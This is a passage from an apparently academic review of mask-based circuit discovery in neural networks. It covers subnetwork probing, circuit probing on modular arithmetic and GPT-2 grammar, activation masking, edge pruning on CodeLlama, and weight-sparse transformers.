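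The ablation results differed from those of random networks in three of six cases for ResNet-50 and in all four cases for BERT-Small. The control didn't cover Wide ResNet-50. The evidence for structural compositionality is therefore good for these two language tasks and mixed for vision.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* used a different test, which supports the worry that learning a mask can create functions. It took a small transformer that could continue repeated sequences and scrambled its weights, which removed this ability. Subnetwork probing matched the original model's outputs much better on the intact network, but it could also partly match them on the scrambled network, especially when it replaced the removed parts with zeros. The method is therefore somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

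### Objections to the ablation evidence

Lepori and colleagues tried different settings for the mask search and kept the ones that gave the largest ablation gap on validation data. They didn't use the gap to train individual masks, but it influenced which masks they reported. They then used the settings chosen for the trained networks on the random networks, without tuning them separately.

If the question is whether a separable subnetwork exists, it makes sense to look hard for one, because a bad choice of settings could hide it. Searching on the random networks might not have changed much, because a gap requires the remaining weights to be good at something. Still, a fair control would have given both kinds of network the same search. The result held in only three of six cases, so even a small reduction would weaken it.

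A second problem is that one subroutine may be more fragile than the other. If almost any damage to the network impairs "inside" more than "contact", then removing the "inside" subnetwork will produce the expected gap whether or not those weights are special. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use double dissociation, the standard neuroscientists developed for this problem. Damage to one part must impair the first function and spare the second, while damage to another part must do the reverse. Fragility can explain one of these results but not both. By this standard, the two cases in each task should be judged together, and a task with only one significant ablation is weak evidence. Removing random sets of weights of the same size would also be a useful check.

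The method also requires someone to name the subroutines in advance. A network might divide the Inside-Contact task in a way no person would think of, and the test would score it as non-compositional. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that unsupervised methods could avoid the problem. They also say that their results can't be interpreted without ablations and control models, and that the link between structural compositionality and generalising to new combinations is still unclear. The link failed in a transformer that Vegner and colleagues describe. Its activity contained the variables needed to solve new combinations, but the model didn't use them on unfamiliar problems and got those wrong.

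### Later evidence

Later researchers have mostly used other methods to study this question. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) used learned masks to split classifiers into smaller components, then checked whether the components together still gave the original model's answers. They focused on inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where a split network's answers are most likely to change. Language transformers mostly passed this test, while vision models often failed. Lepori and colleagues found the same difference between language and vision, but this study isn't a replication of theirs because its components correspond to classes rather than subroutines.

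How clearly a network splits a task into parts seems to depend a lot on how it was trained. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once. They removed each weight in turn to see which rules it affected, then kept only the most important weights for one rule. In networks trained without a sparsity penalty, these subnetworks were large and performed their rule incompletely. An ℓ1 penalty during training made them compact and accurate. In the deepest hidden layer, a score measuring how concentrated each weight's importance was on particular rules rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a fairly strong one. An ℓ2 penalty had a much smaller effect.

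Ranking weights by their individual effects leaves far less room to build a new function than learning a mask does. But each of the five rules had its own output units, which makes some separation near the output almost inevitable. Csordás and colleagues found that shared inputs and outputs predicted weight sharing better than task similarity did. The odd-one-out tasks are a stricter test of separation because both subroutines feed into the same answer.

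Saha and colleagues give a reason to interpret the failed ablations cautiously. They studied recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, trained on 11 cognitive tasks. Earlier researchers had found no separation between tasks in the versions with tanh activations. For a pair of tasks with no shared computation, Saha and colleagues measured a double dissociation score of 0.00 when they assigned neurons to one task or the other. They then learned a rotation of the network's activity, so that each new direction mixed many neurons, and removed directions instead of neurons. The score rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when they allowed more general linear transformations. The two computations were separate, but selecting neurons could not have isolated them. A mask on weights has a similar limit, because it can only keep or delete the existing weights.

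## From weights to neurons and activations

The gates that mask single weights can also control whole neurons, their outputs, or the connections between larger parts of a model. Using fewer gates gives the search fewer ways to build a function the model never learned, but the result describes the model in less detail.

*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) presents a Python library that adds masks to models from Hugging Face's Transformers collection, including GPT-2, BERT, ResNet and ViT. The library learns masks on frozen models by continuous sparsification or with hard concrete gates, and offers magnitude pruning as a baseline. With either learned method, the user can mask single weights or whole neurons. A neuron here is one column of a weight matrix, so closing its gate removes all the weights in that column. An attention block in GPT-2 Small has about 2.4 million weights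 but only about 3,000 columns.

To illustrate the library, Lepori and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and multiplication and learned a mask for each. The two subnetworks were almost identical in the first layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, but overlapped very little in the second layer's MLP and two of that layer's attention heads. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks share weights near the input, but the example compares only one pair of masks and includes no ablation.

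### Circuit probing

The odd-one-out test evaluated subnetworks by their answers to a task. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) look instead for something the model computes before it reaches its answer. To continue "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model probably needs to represent the subject as plural.

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. If a block works out whether the subject is plural, some of its neurons should add one kind of output for plural subjects and another for singular ones. Circuit probing searches for those neurons:

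1. Choose a variable, such as the number of the subject, and label every example with its value.
2. Choose one block, freeze the model, and attach a gate to each neuron in the block.
3. Train the mask parameters with continuous sparsification so that the block's outputs cluster by label, with an ℓ0 penalty on the neurons kept.
4. Pick one random example per label and store the masked block's output for it. Classify new examples by the closest stored output.
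5. Invert the mask, run the whole model, and see what it can no longer do.

Step 3 uses the soft nearest neighbours loss. For each example, the loss compares its output with every other output in the batch and computes what share of the total similarity comes from examples with the same label. Training increases this share. Suppose a singular example shares a batch with one other singular example and two plural ones. If all the outputs are equally similar, the share is 1/3. If the singular outputs point one way and the plural outputs point the opposite way, it rises to 1/(1 + 2e⁻²), or about 0.79.

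Step 4 leaves the classifier almost nothing to learn, which reduces the risk that it learns the task by itself, as ordinary probes can. The mask is still trained on the labels, so some risk remains. Lepori and colleagues also trained a linear probe with the same clustering loss, and it mostly failed, so the loss alone doesn't explain the method's results.

### Tests on arithmetic

The first tests used small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after a division. One model computed a² − b² modulo 113, which it could have done by squaring both numbers or by multiplying a + b by a − b. Circuit probing decoded a² and −b² with 99% accuracy, but a + b and a − b with 1%, and the mask kept no neurons for these two. Fine-tuning also supported the squaring method, since the model learned to compute a² faster than a new network did and a + b more slowly. Removing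 the a² circuit cut accuracy from 100% to 0.8%, but that circuit held 53% of the parameters, so removing it could have disrupted other computations too.

A second model learned two tasks that both required *a* modulo 29. Task 1 also required *b* modulo 31, and Task 2 also required *c* modulo 23. The table gives the model's accuracy after each ablation.

| Circuit removed | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
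| a, found on Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| a, found on Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| b | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| c | 48% | 4.8% |

Removing the circuit for a ruined both tasks, while removing the circuit for b or c did more damage to the task that needs that variable. This double dissociation is only partial, because accuracy on the other task was still only 28% or 48%. The circuits for b and c overlapped almost completely in one of the attention block's two weight matrices, so Lepori and colleagues removed weights only from the other. For comparison, they also tried amnesic probing, which erases everything a linear probe could use to recover a variable. It cut accuracy on both tasks to below 5% in every case, so it showed no dissociation.

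The third model computed a² + b modulo 113 and showed grokking, meaning it fitted its training examples long before it could handle new ones. Its accuracy on new examples rose slowly for 10,000 epochs, then climbed to nearly 100% by epoch 17,500. According to circuit probing, the a² circuit formed gradually and passed 90% accuracy before epoch 10,000. Ordinary probes decoded a² perfectly from very early in training, when the model still couldn't solve the task.

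The model's task doesn't require b², but ordinary probes decoded it with 100% accuracy too. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to its chance level of 50%. Chance is this high because pairs of numbers have the same square modulo 113. For example, 4 and 109 both give 16. The classifier stores an output for one number in each pair, so a block that only passes on the identity of its input number will get half the answers right. An ordinary probe can learn which numbers go with which square, so it can decode b² even if the model never computes it.

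The ablation was less successful at telling the two variables apart, because removing the supposed b² circuit also wrecked the model. Lepori and colleagues reply that the mask had failed to find b², so the effect of removing those neurons is hard to predict. This is reasonable, but it means that an ablation is not enough by itself, because a search for a variable that the model doesn't compute can still return neurons that the model needs for something else.

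### Grammar in GPT-2

The language model test was whether GPT-2 gave "are" a higher probability than "is" after openings such as "the farmers that the taxi driver admires". In GPT-2 Small, removing the circuit from the attention block of layer 6 caused the largest drop in performance. Performance also dropped on sentences with two distracting nouns, although the mask was trained only on sentences with one.

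As a control, Lepori and colleagues removed five random sets of neurons from outside the circuit, each as large as the circuit, and this did no harm. When they removed the circuit itself, the model still produced sensible words, but for "The surgeons behind the dancer", "are" dropped out of its fifteen most likely next words and "is" entered the list. The damage therefore seems specific to grammatical number. However, the control used only neurons that the mask had discarded, which may matter less to the model in general.

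The same block contained a circuit for matching pronouns such as "themselves" to the right noun. It shared few neurons with the subject–verb circuit, even though both depend on a noun's number.

In GPT-2 Medium, circuit probing found a pronoun circuit in layer 7 but no subject–verb circuit, since no single ablation did much damage. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly, which a search of one block at a time can't confirm. They warn that the method can't yet show that a model does not perform some computation.

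Another difficulty is that the ablation assumes each neuron in the circuit has only one role. Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan, in *Subnetworks and Superposition*, report neurons with several roles, and Lepori and colleagues accept that their assumption is unlikely to hold completely. The ℓ0 penalty can reduce the number of shared neurons in a circuit, but a neuron mask can't keep one of a neuron's roles and remove another. A weight mask can partly do this, because it can keep some of the neuron's connections and remove others.

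### Masking activations

*Circuit Compositions* moves the gates to activations, the numbers that neurons output. For an activation z, the model passes on this mixture:

σ(βs) · z + (1 − σ(βs)) · z̃

The replacement value z̃ is either zero or the neuron's average activation over examples of the task. If z is 2 and the average is 1.5, an open gate passes on 2, a closed gate passes on 1.5, and a gate of 0.1 passes on 1.55. Using the average removes the neuron's information about the current example but keeps its usual activation, which later layers may rely on.

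The loss measures the difference between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, and adds λ times the sum of the gates. The search therefore optimises faithfulness rather than accuracy, because the circuit has to reproduce the model's behaviour even when the model is wrong.

The researchers tested the method on circuits they already knew, using Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights. Activation pruning recovered every neuron in the compiled circuits for four programs, with perfect faithfulness. One of the compiled models was only 42% accurate, and its circuit reproduced its behaviour, including its mistakes. But these models were tiny, with at most six layers and inputs of four symbols, and compiled neurons have much more clearly defined functions than trained ones.

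The main experiment used a transformer with 58 million parameters, trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. Each of the ten circuits had a faithfulness score of at least 0.90 on its own operation. A score of 1 means that the circuit's output probabilities are identical to the full model's. The size of the circuits depended heavily on λ, as the results for "copy" show.

| λ | Activations kept | Faithfulness |
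|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.2% | 0.228 |
| 10⁻³ | 10.5% | 0.833 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.3% | 0.943 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 16.2% | 0.992 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 29.8% | 0.999 |

These penalties are much larger than those Savarese and colleagues tried for pruning, and here λ does control the sparsity. The table also shows that the "copy" circuit has no natural boundary, since a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.999 is more than twice the size of one with 0.943.

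Average faithfulness can also be misleading. The "copy" circuit scored 0.64 on the "swap" operation, which exchanges the first and last symbols. Most of the output is the same for both operations, but the circuit scored only 0.01 at the positions where they differ.

Combining circuits sometimes produced a new ability. "Echo" outputs a string and then repeats its last symbol. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit can do this, but a circuit with the activations of both solved 78% of "echo" problems. The model may build operations from reusable parts, or the ability may have returned because the full model can already do "echo" and enough of its activations were restored. Adding the same number of random activations to the "repeat" circuit would help to distinguish these explanations. Other combinations reduced performance. The "echo" circuit solved 93% of "echo" problems alone,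 but only 6% when combined with the "reverse" circuit.

### What replaces a removed activation

The value used to replace a removed neuron's activation affects which neurons the search keeps. In *Circuit Compositions*, masks trained with zeros as the replacement values kept notably different neurons from masks trained with averages, even when both circuits for the same operation were highly faithful. A circuit's behaviour therefore depends partly on the values that replace the neurons it leaves out.

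An average can even supply a signal that the circuit would otherwise have to compute. The averages for "copy" come only from examples that contain the instruction to copy. A neuron that detects this instruction may have nearly the same activation in all of them, so the mask can remove the neuron and its average will still indicate that the instruction is present.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a similar problem with activation patching, which replaces activations with those from a second, slightly different example. In one of their tasks, the model must decide whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. Both examples in a pair use the same variable name, so patching doesn't reveal the part of the model that copies the name. Gao and colleagues instead replace removed activations with their averages over the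 model's whole training distribution, which they found gives much more complete circuits.

A complete circuit includes everything the model uses for a task. The penalty on size works against completeness because it discourages keeping spare copies of a mechanism. *Circuit Compositions* does not guarantee completeness, and notes that existing tests for it require a lot of computation when circuits are large.

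### Gates on connections, and larger models

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar et al., 2024) puts the gates on edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. Gating edges can show that an attention head matters to one later head but not to another. A removed edge carries the activation from a corrupted example, such as the same sentence with different names. The gates use the hard concrete distribution, and an extra loss term pushes them towards a chosen sparsity.

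They compared three methods on GPT-2 Small. In the task, a sentence names two people and says that one of them gave something away, and the model has to name the recipient. Each method had 200 examples and removed 96.6% of the edges. The table shows how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the full model's, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

| Method | KL divergence | Time |
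|---|---|---|
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |
| Greedy search, testing one edge at a time | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Scoring all edges at once by a linear approximation | 3.47 | 21 seconds |

Edge pruning also works on a much larger model, CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. On true-or-false logic problems, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25% when the prompt contained instructions, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit gave the same answer as the full model 90% of the time, so their answers differ more than their accuracy does. When the prompt contained worked examples instead, edge pruning found a circuit of 1,464 edges. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which alone scored 72.5% on the instruction prompts, so the model probably uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

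The search on CodeLlama used 32 high-end GPUs, and a circuit with a thousand edges is still hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues add that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model computes its answer. Their results don't show that hard concrete gates are better than continuous sparsification, because they compared their method only with methods that don't learn gates.

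*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies continuous sparsification to a larger language model, using it to select features from sparse autoencoders placed at intervals along the residual stream instead of at every layer. It reports cleaner circuits with less computation. Each gate controls a feature that researchers may be able to interpret, which avoids some of the problems with neurons that have several roles. However, the circuit can only be as accurate as the autoencoders' description of the model.

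### Making the model itself sparse

Researchers can train a less tangled model instead of searching for a small circuit in a tangled one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand.

To find circuits in these models, they learned a mask over neurons and other small units. Like BinMask, this search uses a hard mask throughout training and approximates the gradient. Neither stage uses continuous sparsification. They also tried hard concrete gates for both stages, but the gates did not beat their own methods.

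Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller for the same performance on a task. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 units and 9 connections. Removing circuits like this one severely damaged the model's performance on the tasks those circuits perform.

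The best evidence comes from a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs supports a circuit more strongly than a high faithfulness score on the examples used to find it.

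The disadvantage is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two, but call the results preliminary.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduce the compute needed by starting from a trained model. They fine-tune it with a random gate on every attention link between two tokens. The model calculates each gate's probability of opening from the tokens, so, unlike with a fixed mask, the open links vary between inputs. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the loss near a set limit. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B used 0.44%, with only slightly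 higher losses than before.

Circuits in the fine-tuned models were much smaller. On a task of copying a string of letters, 9 attention heads accounted for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer after fine-tuning, compared with 61 before. Draye and colleagues found these heads by ranking each one's individual effect, without learning a mask. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the 9 heads explain the fine-tuned model and not necessarily the original, which may really have used many more.
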